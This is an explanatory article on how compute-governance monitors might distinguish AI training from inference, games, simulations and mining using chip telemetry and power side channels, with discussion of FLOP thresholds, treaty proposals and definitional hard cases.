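# Distinguishing AI training from other computation by inspecting workloads

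## What a workload monitor is and why one is proposed

A workload monitor is a program or instrument that infers what kind of computation a processor is doing. The monitors that researchers have proposed for governing artificial intelligence are meant to answer a narrow yes-or-no question, which Rahman and Tajdari (2026) state in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* as "Is a monitored GPU being used for training?" They would let a verifier check what a machine is running without having to trust its operator's account. Most designs use physical readings instead of inspecting the operator's code and data. Some readings come from the chip, which reports its own power draw, temperature and memory use (telemetry). Others come from outside the chip, for instance from a probe on the cable that supplies its current (a side channel).

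### One chip, many jobs

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. An ordinary central processor has at most a few dozen fast cores, each working through its own instructions, while a GPU has thousands of simpler arithmetic units running in step. Engineers designed GPUs for games, which must compute the colours of several million pixels dozens of times a second and can compute most of them in parallel. GPUs also suit simulations of weather or airflow, which update millions of small cells by one rule, and neural networks, whose work consists almost entirely of multiplying large tables of numbers. A GPU running at full capacity is therefore weak evidence of any particular kind of work.

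The chips in AI data centres are similar to those in gaming computers. Shavit (2023) writes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that the main difference is how fast they pass data to one another: 900 gigabytes per second for Nvidia's H100, against 64 for the RTX 4090, a gaming card. Large training runs need that speed because they spread one network over hundreds or thousands of chips, but a small run on a single chip does not.

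A neural network is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. During inference, the chip runs the finished formula on an input, such as text or an image, to produce an answer. This computation is called a forward pass, and it doesn't change the parameters. Training changes the parameters in steps. In each step, the chip runs a forward pass on some examples and measures how wrong the output is. It then runs a backward pass, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. Finally, it runs the optimizer update, which writes the new parameter values. A training run repeats this cycle thousands or millions of times.

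Engineers size both kinds of work in FLOP, single floating-point arithmetic operations. Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word, and for each token a forward pass uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. That makes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, which adds 4. Hence the usual rules of thumb:

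- training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens
- inference FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

The rules are rough because they leave out some computation that grows with the length of the text. For models that use only part of the network at a time, the parameter count includes only the active parameters.

Training a small language model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁰, FLOP. The finished model uses 2 × 10¹² FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer. Sixty million such answers therefore take as much computation as the training did, and a popular service can produce that many. Because the total amount of computation on a chip doesn't show whether the chip was used for training, a monitor has to look at how the computation proceeds over time.

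### Who wants to know

Some proposals rely on cloud companies, which rent out computing power and already know a good deal about their customers. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that these companies act as intermediaries for AI regulation, much as banks do for money-laundering rules. They argued that a provider could probably use billing records and basic technical data to determine what type of workload a customer ran and how much computation it used.

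The test case was US Executive Order 14110, which from October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. The government had also begun, under the order, to require cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. It rescinded the order in January 2025.

American interest in rented chips has outlasted it. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a licence requirement for data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. A provider can largely work out from its contracts and invoices whether it does this. A reporting duty for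 training is different, because someone has to establish what the chips did.

Treaty proposals ask for more, and from less cooperative operators. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out the articles of an agreement led by the United States and China, with these limits on training:

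- Above 10²² FLOP, a government must report the run before it starts, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it.
- Above 10²³ FLOP, the agreement bans post-training, meaning further training of a model that already exists.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, it bans training altogether, apart from exceptions that the treaty's technical body may grant for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars.

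Training below 10²² FLOP does not require permission. Under a separate rule, any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s must be housed in a declared and monitored facility. Governments must keep a register of these clusters and update it at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The figures have not changed since. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, repeats all four, and the conference version that Scher and colleagues presented in 2026 keeps 10²², 10²⁴ and the 16-chip limit. The draft describes its figures as best guesses. They are strict enough that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, would have been illegal, since it took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

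Someone with an undeclared cluster just inside the size limit could cross the reporting threshold, but reaching the banned size would be impractical. By the draft's arithmetic, 16 H100s working at half their top speed in a low-precision number format would take 7.3 days to reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the banned size of 10²⁴ FLOP.

A monitor that can tell training from other work is needed because Scher and colleagues want existing AI services to keep running. Otherwise, an agreement could simply order the chips switched off, which an inspector can check easily. Their draft permits inference but forbids large training runs on the same hardware, and it requires chips to be powered down wherever verification cannot give enough assurance. A good monitor would therefore allow the chips to stay on. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), who compared eight treaty proposals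 in *How to Catch a GPU*, make much the same case that shutdown remains the reliable last resort, while checking workloads makes the regime cheaper and easier to accept.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that classifying a chip's activity from readings like power consumption would probably be difficult against a determined state. They saw more promise in throttling the connections between groups of chips, which would make large-scale training inefficient but leave text inference efficient. By 2026 researchers had working classifiers, and part of the debate was about who controls the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, chose to use the verifier's own current probe instead of the chip's telemetry, because the operator's software reads out that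 telemetry.

Even a perfect yes-or-no monitor would not be enough to show whether a training run exceeded a legal limit. The limits apply to the total FLOP used in a run, and the monitor only establishes that a given chip was training at a given time. The verifier would still have to multiply each chip's training hours by its speed, add up the results, and watch for operators who split a run into pieces that each stay under the limit.

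### The exemption for personal devices

Most of these proposals leave out personal devices. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only the use of thousands of AI chips over several months. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer GPUs and leave open whether they could be used to break an agreement. MIRI chose its limits to exclude most household use. Shavit considers it morally unacceptable to enforce rules on small-scale training through hardware, because that would mean policing what citizens do on their own computers.

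For now, the exemption does little to weaken verification. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. One H100 running at half its rated 16-bit speed would train the billion-parameter model from the example above in just under three days, so a hobbyist could feasibly train it on a home computer in roughly one to four weeks. To reach 10²² FLOP, the same computer would have to run continuously for one to three years, even on the generous assumptions behind the 7.3-day figure.

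The danger threshold may not stay at 10²². Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. To keep the same abilities out of reach, a verifier would have to shrink the limit on unmonitored clusters at the same pace. A limit of sixteen H100s would fall to about 1.8 after two years and 0.2, the equivalent of an ordinary home computer, after four. The limit would reach the level of a home computer sooner if consumer chips got faster or a single invention made training much more efficient. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, produced a 7.2-fold saving in computation on its own.

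Shavit knew that algorithms and chips would improve but was less worried. He thought frontier models most needed watching, because their abilities are new and society has had no time to prepare for them. AI companies keep spending more on computation to build these models, so home computers will always be far behind and can stay exempt for a long time. But if some fixed level of ability is dangerous no matter who has it, steady progress in algorithms will eventually end the exemption. Scher and colleagues hold this second view, yet they still do not want monitors in people's homes. They doubt that monitoring consumer computers is possible and consider it morally undesirable in any case. Instead, they propose restricting research that makes training cheaper, which is a drastic way to keep the exemption.

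Smaller limits also make chips harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably spot facilities drawing more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. Monitoring chips whose location is known is less affected by smaller limits, because it works chip by chip. A monitor built into every device would make the search unnecessary, but Shavit objected to that kind of monitor.

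Limited technical evidence about personal devices does exist. Rahman and Tajdari included three consumer GPUs, one of them in a laptop, among the nine GPU models they tested, to see whether their classifier would work on different hardware.

### How to score a monitor

A monitor divides its measurements into short stretches of time, called windows, and classifies each one instead of waiting to classify the whole run. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a window lasts 5 seconds and counts as training if it contains at least one complete optimizer step. This rule settles the obvious cases, but a definition of training also has to cover difficult ones.

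Each judgement has four possible outcomes. The table shows how many of each to expect from 10,000 windows with training and 10,000 without, using the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured. They tested on runs that the classifier had not been trained on, and nobody tried to disguise the workloads.

| | Monitor flags training | Monitor does not flag training |
|---|---|---|
| Training took place | 9,890 (detections) | 110 (misses) |
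| No training took place | 306 (false alarms) | 9,694 (correct passes) |

The top row gives the detection rate, known in machine learning as recall, of 9,890 out of 10,000, or 98.9 per cent. The bottom row gives the false-positive rate of 306 out of 10,000, or 3.06 per cent. Neither figure means much without the other, since a monitor that flagged everything would have a perfect detection rate.

A verifier can also choose to miss less training by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. The classifier in this test gives each window a probability of training, and the verifier sets the threshold for raising an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator hunting for secret training to set a low threshold and accept false alarms, and a cloud company to set a higher one to avoid bothering honest customers.

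It also matters whether a published rate refers to windows or to runs. A week-long run contains more than 120,000 windows of 5 seconds, so a monitor can miss a good share of them and still detect the run. Over a week, the monitor also has just as many chances to wrongly flag a machine that is doing other work.

The last quantity is the base rate, the share of monitored windows or devices in which training occurs. The table leaves it out and is based on an assumed equal number of windows in each row. The base rate was high in Rahman and Tajdari's full collection, where 867 of 1,404 runs (62 per cent) were training. It must be far lower among home computers on an ordinary evening. When it is low enough, most alarms will be false, even from a monitor with the error rates above.

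## Deciding what counts as training

How rare training is among home computers depends on what counts as training. Some home computers run games that train a small neural network hundreds of times a second to get the lighting right. Someone has to define what a monitor is meant to detect before deciding whether it should flag these computers, and better sensors can't replace that definition. The definition also determines what the monitor must measure.

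### Four candidate definitions

There are four natural places to draw the line:

- The parameter test: a network's parameters change.
- The backward-pass test: the chip runs a backward pass.
- The improvement test: a model above a given size gets better.
- The total test: a training run exceeds a given number of operations.

The parameter test is closest to the ordinary meaning of "training". Scher and colleagues use a version of it in their draft treaty, which defines a training run as any process that "optimizes an AI's parameters", whether by gradients (the output of the backward pass) or by other methods of search and learning. This definition covers fine-tuning, which trains a finished model a little further on new examples, but not prompting, which changes how a model behaves without changing its parameters.

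To apply the parameter test directly, a monitor would have to read the chip's memory at two times, know which numbers are parameters, and compare them. Power and temperature readings would not make this comparison possible. Shavit proposed firmware that would, by saving occasional snapshots of the parameters. Even with snapshots, the monitor would have to rule out harmless explanations, since the numbers in memory also change when an operator loads a different model.

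The backward-pass test is easier to apply from outside because it concerns the activity rather than its result. The repeating cycle of forward pass, backward pass and update leaves traces in a chip's power draw, which a monitor can look for without seeing the parameters. The 5-second rule in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* is slightly stricter because it requires a window to contain a complete optimizer step. Some training has no backward pass. In evolution strategies, for example, a program makes random changes to the parameters, runs forward passes to see which changes help, and moves the parameters in that direction.

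The improvement test is closest to what regulators worry about, but it is the hardest to apply. Memory use gives a rough upper limit on a model's size, but no reading from the chip shows whether the model improved. The verifier would need access to the model to test it before and after the workload. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by the resulting model's abilities. They settled for counting computation because nobody can confidently predict those abilities before training, and the model already exists by the time it can be tested.

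A model's parameter count is also a poor guide to how much computation went into training it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how companies should apply the European Union's AI Act, include estimates of training computation for eight models with roughly a billion parameters. One has 600 million parameters and took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, because its developer used 36 trillion tokens. Another has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The smaller model took 1.7 times as much computation with less than a sixth of the parameters.

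For the total test, the Commission gives a formula that works from the hardware:

training FLOP = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × share of the peak achieved

One image model in the guidelines took 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100. At half the chip's peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second, that comes to about 10²³ FLOP. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 per cent. The total also depends on how operations are counted. The Commission counts them all equally, whatever their numerical precision, while the draft treaty converts them to 16-bit equivalents wherever that gives the higher figure.

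A chip's total operation count doesn't separate training from inference, so the total test has to be combined with one of the other tests to determine which operations to count.

### Seven hard cases

The table applies the four tests to cases where people could reasonably disagree. It uses a billion parameters as the size for the improvement test and 10²² FLOP, the draft treaty's reporting threshold, for the total test.

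| Hard case | Parameters change | Backward pass runs | Model over 1 billion parameters improves | Training exceeds 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game that trains a lighting network | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Keyboard that learns on the phone | Yes, but on a server | Yes | No | No |
| Hobbyist fine-tuning an image model | Yes | Yes | If the model is large enough | No |
| Reinforcement learning of a large model | Yes | Only during updates | If the training works | May depend on whether attempts count |
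| Model that adapts in use | Yes | Usually | If the model is large enough | Only if many users share it |
| Run that discards its updates | No lasting change | Yes | No | May depend on whether discarded work counts |
| Simulation that computes gradients | No | Yes | No | No, if only networks count |

The game is the clearest case of harmless training. Simulating light that bounces between several surfaces takes a lot of computation. *Real-time Neural Radiance Caching for Path Tracing* (Müller, Rousselle and colleagues, 2021) describes a graphics program that follows each ray for a short distance and uses a small network to estimate the rest. The network starts from scratch and trains while the program renders, because a network trained in advance might fail on a new scene. Each frame includes four optimizer updates on a total of 65,536 examples. At 60 frames per second, a 5-second window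 contains 1,200 complete updates, so a monitor with the 5-second rule should flag every window.

Players already have this technique at home in Nvidia's *Portal With RTX*, a free add-on to the puzzle game Portal. Nvidia's *Half-Life 2 RTX Playable Demo Out Now* describes a second game whose networks train on the player's live game data.

This training uses very little computation. The 2021 network has layers only 64 units wide, so it has just 20,000 to 25,000 parameters. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per example, training it uses roughly 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, and a player would need more than 500 years of non-stop play to reach 10²² FLOP. Nvidia describes the version in Half-Life 2 RTX as a grid of networks, so it may be bigger. Even if it used a hundred times the computation, the player would need more than five years.

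Phone keyboards show that whether a device is training can depend on how the work is divided between machines. Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android, uses federated learning, in which phones send back what they have learned from users instead of the text. According to Google's *Learn how Gboard gets better*, the feature is on by default and works only while the phone is charging, on Wi-Fi and not in use. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that phones calculated gradients under Google's older system. The phones therefore ran the backward pass, while a server updated the shared model. In the system that Google has since put into production, phones upload encrypted data and the servers do all the training. A user would hardly notice the difference, but a phone that moves to the new system no longer counts as training under the backward-pass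 test.

The total training compute is small here too. Daly and colleagues trained a Japanese model in 3,000 rounds with 6,500 contributions each. The largest models in the new system have 10 million parameters. A model of that size would reach 10²² FLOP on the same schedule only if each contribution contained more than eight million tokens, which is more than anyone types in a month.

Someone who fine-tunes an image model at home, perhaps to imitate a drawing style, is training in the ordinary sense of the word. If the model has more than a billion parameters, the hobbyist also meets the improvement test. Many hobbyists leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small add-on, so a verifier comparing snapshots would have to know to look for the add-on. However, five hours of fine-tuning is far below the draft treaty's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP. A home computer would need one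 to three years to perform even 10²² FLOP, which is more than a thousand times what the fine-tuning uses.

Reinforcement learning is a harder case because it matters to regulators and much of it is inference. A model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training then makes the successful attempts more likely. As a rule of thumb, inference takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token and training takes 6, so generating the attempts accounts for a quarter of the computation if the developer trains on all of them. If the developer keeps one attempt in ten, generation accounts for 20 FLOP out of every 26, or 77 per cent. Chips that only generate attempts never run a backward pass, and their work can look the same as serving customers.

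The European Commission counts training computation in two ways. For most general-purpose models, it counts only the computation that contributes directly to parameter updates. To decide whether a model belongs in the AI Act's top tier, for models with "systemic risk", it counts more, including the forward passes that generate private training data. The attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning fit that description. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the broader count includes the computation used to generate all 100, which makes it more than four times the narrower count. The choice of count could therefore determine whether a run is legal.

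When a model keeps training while in use, it is unclear where one run ends and the next begins. Suppose a chatbot with a billion parameters trained on every 1,000-token conversation it had. Each conversation would add 6 × 10¹² FLOP. If all users shared one set of parameters, the service would pass the 10²² FLOP threshold after about 1.7 billion conversations, which a popular product could reach. If each user had a separate copy, every copy would stay far below the threshold, although the chips would do the same amount of work. A limit on total training compute therefore needs a rule for adding up updates to the same model, however long they continue.

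Some training leaves no result. During the older system's training of the Japanese keyboard model, 6.5 million phones received work at least once but never finished it, for instance because they no longer met the conditions for taking part. Researchers also calculate gradients just to study a network. The Commission lets companies leave out exploratory research that improves a model only through what people learn from it. That is reasonable when a company reports its own figures in good faith. A verifier who doesn't trust the operator can't easily tell whether the operator deleted the new parameters or copied them elsewhere, so the verifier would do better to count the work.

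The backward-pass test also flags non-AI computation that uses the same mathematics without any neural network or learning. Weather forecasters run a simulation of the atmosphere forward, compare it with observations, and then work backward through the calculation to find how to adjust the starting conditions. Aircraft designers use the same method to refine the shape of a wing.

### Why size matters more than kind

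People who propose limits on AI training don't want to stop the game, the keyboard or the hobbyist. But a monitor that uses the backward-pass test would flag all three, correctly by its own definition, and a more accurate classifier would flag them more reliably. With a threshold of 10²² FLOP, the verifier doesn't have to decide whether a lighting network counts as training, because an hour of play uses about a five-millionth of that amount.

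Size is also more informative about danger than anything else a monitor is likely to see. Shavit notes that training a model for a good purpose or for crime uses the same hardware and differs at most in code and data, so a monitor that reads only power or memory use can't tell the two apart. But total computation has a track record as an indicator of what models can do. The Commission chose it as a criterion partly because it combines the number of parameters and the number of examples in one figure, which companies can estimate fairly easily.

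Training compute is still only a proxy, and it produces both false positives and false negatives. The Commission lists models that would use 10²⁴ FLOP but not count as general-purpose, such as one that only plays chess or one that only predicts the weather. The Commission therefore pairs its threshold of 10²³ FLOP with a condition on what the model can generate, and makes exceptions for models that turn out to have narrow abilities. The exemptions in the draft treaty serve the same purpose.

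The more serious objection to a limit on total operations is that it would miss small models that do harm. Shavit's example is computer vision for terrorist drones, which may need only a few consumer GPUs to train. The backward-pass test would be little help, because it would also flag every lighting network and every hobbyist's model. Catching the drone model would require inspecting code and data on private computers, which Shavit rejects on ethical grounds.

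The treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared also differ on size, with bans beginning anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Scher and Thiergart call the size of a pre-training run only "sometimes a proxy for risk", and think agreements may eventually have to cover inference as well. If they do, telling training from inference will matter less.

For now, the distinction between training and other computation matters a great deal, but only for large workloads. A weather centre and a chatbot company can both exceed 10²² FLOP without training anything, and a limit on all computation would shut them down. Rule-writers can sensibly set aside workloads too small to matter before classifying the rest. This removes most of the awkward cases and lets them focus on reinforcement learning, shared models that keep learning, discarded updates and very large simulations.

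### When a crude test is enough

A definition of training doesn't have to be exact if an alarm only starts an inquiry. European law already uses a threshold this way. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches or exceeds the most advanced models. A company can contest the resulting classification, but it bears the burden of proof, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the guidelines.

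A workload monitor could do the same. If it flagged a weather centre for running backward passes, the centre could show inspectors its code. This favours a broad definition of training, because inspectors can correct a false alarm but would not investigate a run that the monitor missed. A verifier should therefore count reinforcement learning attempts as training, along with any updates that an operator claims to have discarded, and let the operator argue for excluding them.

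The argument is much weaker for personal devices. A data centre has records and staff who can answer questions, and there are few enough large ones for inspectors to visit. Nvidia reported that more than a million people had played games remade with its Remix tool even before the tool included the lighting network. If each such player could set off an alarm, inspectors would have to examine a private computer because its owner had played a game. On a home computer, the size test would have to come before the alarm, but the monitor would then have to keep a running total of the owner's activity for a year or more.

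## How training, games, simulations and inference load a processor

A monitor has to recognise training before it can add up how much someone has done. It can do so because a program's structure determines how busy a chip's arithmetic units are, how much data moves to and from memory, what the chip sends to other chips, and how all of this varies over time.

### Operations per byte

A chip has to move numbers out of memory before it can calculate with them, and the slower of these two steps limits how fast the program runs. Which step is slower depends on the program's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves to or from memory.

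*LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) lists Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, as able to perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations and move 4.8 trillion bytes of data a second. The ratio of the two, 206 operations per byte, is the chip's balance point. A program that performs fewer operations per byte is memory-bound, meaning the arithmetic units spend part of their time waiting for data. One that performs more is compute-bound, meaning the arithmetic units are the bottleneck.

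Now suppose the chip runs a language model with 4 billion parameters of 2 bytes each. In decode, when the model generates its output, the chip reads all 8 billion bytes to produce one token for one user. It does two operations with each parameter, or one per byte. The reading takes 1.7 milliseconds and the arithmetic 0.008, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 per cent of the time. In prefill, when the model reads the user's prompt, it handles all the tokens together. With a 2,000-token prompt, each parameter the chip fetches serves 2,000 tokens, which amounts to 2,000 operations per byte. The chip also has to move intermediate results, which lowers the figure to several hundred, still well above 206.

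Rough figures for other workloads follow from the same kind of arithmetic:

| Workload | Operations per byte | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer update | 0.4 | About a dozen operations and 28 bytes per parameter with Adam, the usual method |
| Grid simulation | 0.5 | About 8 operations per cell, with 8 bytes read and 8 written |
| Decode for one user | 1 | 2 operations per 2-byte parameter |
| Fourier transform on a 512 × 512 × 512 grid | 1.4 | 135 operations and 96 bytes per point |
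| Decode for 32 users at once | Up to 32 | Each parameter fetched serves 32 users |
| Prefill | Several hundred | Each parameter fetched serves the whole prompt |
| Forward and backward passes in training | About 1,000 | Each parameter fetched serves thousands of tokens |
| Many-body simulation of all pairs | Thousands | Each position fetched serves in calculations with many other bodies |

Games have no single figure, because drawing one frame involves many small programs with different needs.

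The balance point also varies by chip and number format. Nvidia's L40S belongs to the same chip generation as the RTX 4090 gaming card and uses a similar type of memory. Its balance point is 419, so more kinds of work are memory-bound on it than on an H200. Scientific programs often use 64-bit numbers ("double precision"). The A100 processes these much more slowly than 16-bit numbers, so its balance point falls to about 5.

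### One training step

Suppose a single H200 trains the same 4-billion-parameter model at half its top speed. It uses the default settings of Wang and colleagues, who process eight texts of 1,024 tokens at a time and do this four times before each update. One step would look roughly like this:

- **0 to 0.13 seconds:** The chip runs the forward pass on the first eight texts. Power climbs towards the 700-watt limit, and intermediate results pile up in memory.
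- **0.13 to 0.40 seconds:** The backward pass uses up those results. Power stays high but fluctuates more.
- **0.40 to 1.59 seconds:** The chip repeats both passes for the other three groups of texts.
- **1.59 to 1.61 seconds:** The optimizer update rewrites the parameters. Memory traffic peaks while the arithmetic units do very little, so power dips.

The backward pass takes about twice as long as the forward pass because each layer needs two matrix multiplications instead of one. One passes the error back to the previous layer, and the other calculates how to change the layer's own parameters. In *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning*, Braga, Kemme and colleagues (2026) found roughly this ratio when they timed six language models on a machine with four A100s. The forward pass took 29 to 34 per cent of the time, the backward pass took 58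 to 65 per cent, and the update and communication between the chips took the remaining 3 to 11 per cent.

The update defines the work as training, but it is the hardest part to detect. In this example it lasts 23 milliseconds, while Wang and colleagues read power every 100 milliseconds, from sensors that may also average over time. A monitor with such readings would have to rely on the repetition of the whole 1.6-second step. Memory use also helps little, because training software usually keeps memory once it has claimed it, so the reported figure stays flat.

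The rhythm becomes much stronger with many chips. Each chip trains on different examples, so the chips have to average their gradients before the update. For this model, each chip would send and receive about 16 gigabytes, which takes about 0.04 seconds over the fast links between H100s but half a second over the 64-gigabyte-per-second connection of a gaming card. Chips can start the exchange while the backward pass is still running, but *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports that most runs still pause at the end of each step. The paper is by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, who had data from production training. A chip's power fell from near its maximum to near idle during these pauses, and most of the variation came in cycles of between a third of a second and five seconds.

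Because all the chips pause together, their drops in power add up. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes hardware to absorb the swings, puts the combined drops at 80 to 95 per cent of a large cluster's load within a fraction of a second. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) shows the resulting square wave for a 70-billion-parameter model on eight machines. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) reports that heavy computation typically fills only 55 to 80 per cent of each cycle. That leaves far more time for communication than Braga and colleagues measured on four chips in one machine. In a large cluster, data crosses slower links and every chip waits for the slowest one.

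Training also stops now and then to save a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which the run can restart after a failure. Saving the parameters and the optimizer's records for the 4-billion-parameter model means writing about 48 gigabytes, which takes 24 seconds at 2 gigabytes per second. Wang and colleagues saw power fall almost to its idle level during each save. But they usually saved every four steps, so these drops are far more frequent in their data than in an ordinary run.

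Some training looks less regular. Braga and colleagues found that two small image models spent up to 20 per cent of their training time waiting for data to load, and a model for medical scans spent 32 per cent waiting for the central processor to prepare its images. When chips hold different layers of one network, they take turns computing, and the peaks in power move from chip to chip.

Training on a home computer with one graphics card involves no gradient exchange, so it lacks the most obvious sign of training in a data centre. The fainter pattern within each training step may also be harder to detect. In Wang and colleagues' traces, the L40S and A100 showed weaker repetition than the newer H100 and H200, and the L40S is the most similar of the four to a gaming card.

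### Inference

For a single request on the H200 from the example, prefill of a 2,000-token prompt would take about 0.03 seconds at high power, and decoding a 500-token answer would then take at least 0.8 seconds at lower power. A busy server handles many requests at once, so its trace has short bursts of prefill on top of a steadier background.

Wang and colleagues recorded 405 serving runs and found that the timing of requests affected the power trace most. While requests kept coming, power rose and fell but did not return to idle. When requests were sparse or came in bursts, the chips ran out of work between them, and the steepest changes in power were about twenty times larger. The load from a public chatbot therefore varies with its users' activity, falling at night and rising in the afternoon, while a training run continues at the same pace until it finishes.

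Bulk inference does not depend on live user demand, so a company that wants summaries of a million documents can keep its chips full for days. If the chips start a group of requests together and the answers have similar lengths, the requests also finish together, and power pulses once per group. Wang and colleagues measured such pulses with a fixed number of requests and a fixed answer length, but real documents would make the pattern less regular. The pulses should also fade in a large facility, because separate servers run out of step and their peaks and troughs partly cancel. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) notes that inference does not create the repeated facility-wide fluctuations that training does.

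Rahman and Tajdari propose a more basic difference. Training uses three times as much energy per token as inference because of the backward pass, which an operator can't skip without giving up the weight update. They expect energy to become a more important clue as evaders learn to defeat the others. But a power meter doesn't measure tokens, and the energy inference uses per token varies by much more than a factor of three. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it fell by a factor of 17 to 72 when a server went from one request at a time to 256. A chatbot server handling few requests at a time can therefore use more energy per token than an efficient training run.

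The factor of three also shrinks when hobbyists train only a small add-on to a model, because the chip can skip most of the calculations for updating parameters. By Wang and colleagues' formulas, the backward pass then takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training takes about twice as much as inference.

### Games

A game repeats one cycle for every frame. The central processor works out what has moved, and the GPU then draws the shapes, fills in their surfaces and calculates the light. At 60 frames per second, the GPU has 16 milliseconds to do this. If it finishes early and the game limits its frame rate, it idles until the next frame. *An Online Learning Methodology for Performance Modeling of Graphics Processors* (2020) recorded this pattern on a small computer with a built-in GPU, where power peaked as the chip drew each frame and dropped as it slept in between. Telemetry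 that arrives every 100 milliseconds doesn't show the cycle because each reading averages about six frames.

Slower changes in load come from the player's actions. When the frame rate is fixed, the load depends on the complexity of the scene, as *On-the-Fly Power-Aware Rendering* (2018) explains. Power might rise when the player walks into a crowded street and fall when they open a menu. Without a frame limit, the GPU starts each frame as soon as it finishes the last, so it can run near full power throughout, and the player's actions change the frame rate instead.

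Games also use parts of the chip that neural networks don't need, such as the units that turn triangles into pixels or trace rays of light. Activity in these units is good evidence of a game, but it doesn't rule out training on the same card. These signs matter mainly for personal devices, because chips such as the H100 have no ray-tracing units and no socket for a screen.

### Simulations

Many scientific simulations advance in time steps, so they repeat similar work, as training does. A step can take from under a millisecond to many seconds. The program also occasionally writes its results to disk, and the load drops much as it does when a training run saves a checkpoint.

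The load from each step depends on the method. Grid simulations of weather or airflow keep memory traffic high and underuse the arithmetic units. When several chips share the grid, each needs only the cells along its neighbours' edges, so communication is light. Other programs use Fourier transforms, which describe a field as a sum of waves. These are also memory-bound, but every chip must exchange data with all the others, which can cause pauses like those for exchanging gradients in training. Many-body programs calculate the forces between stars or atoms. Programs that calculate the force between every pair keep the arithmetic units busy with little memory traffic, but practical ones often skip or approximate distant pairs, which lowers their arithmetic intensity.

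In *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, Cankur, Austin and colleagues analysed 75,703 jobs that ran in March 2025 on Perlmutter, a supercomputer at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. They found that 81 per cent were memory-bound. This figure is based on double-precision arithmetic, which neural networks rarely use, but tests with other number formats also gave about 80 per cent. The forward and backward passes of a large language model are compute-bound, so arithmetic intensity alone should distinguish most scientific jobs from large language model training.

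The type of arithmetic is another clue. Forty-four per cent of the jobs used only the double-precision units. Another 18 per cent combined these with tensor units, circuits built for multiplying matrices. Neural networks depend on tensor units, but some simulations of molecules and materials also consist largely of matrix multiplication, which the A100's tensor units can do in double precision. Only about 10 per cent of jobs used tensor units alone or with 32-bit arithmetic, the patterns most typical of neural networks. Cankur and colleagues didn't identify the programs, so their data can't show how many of these jobs were training.

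A monitor that took high power draw as a sign of intense arithmetic would often be wrong. For the same number of chip-hours, memory-bound jobs on Perlmutter tended to use more energy than compute-bound ones, partly because moving data takes a lot of energy. Idleness may also explain some of the gap, since average GPU activity was about 11 per cent of its peak in a typical compute-bound job and 47 per cent in a typical memory-bound one.

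### Cryptocurrency mining

Cryptocurrency miners search by trial and error for a number that gives a certain result when run through a fixed formula. A mining chip therefore repeats the same short calculation for days, with a flat power trace and almost no network traffic. The calculation uses whole numbers, so the floating-point and tensor units are idle. Memory traffic depends on the currency. Bitcoin's formula needs almost none, while Ethereum's read about 8 kilobytes from random places in memory for every attempt, which made it memory-bound and well suited to gaming cards.

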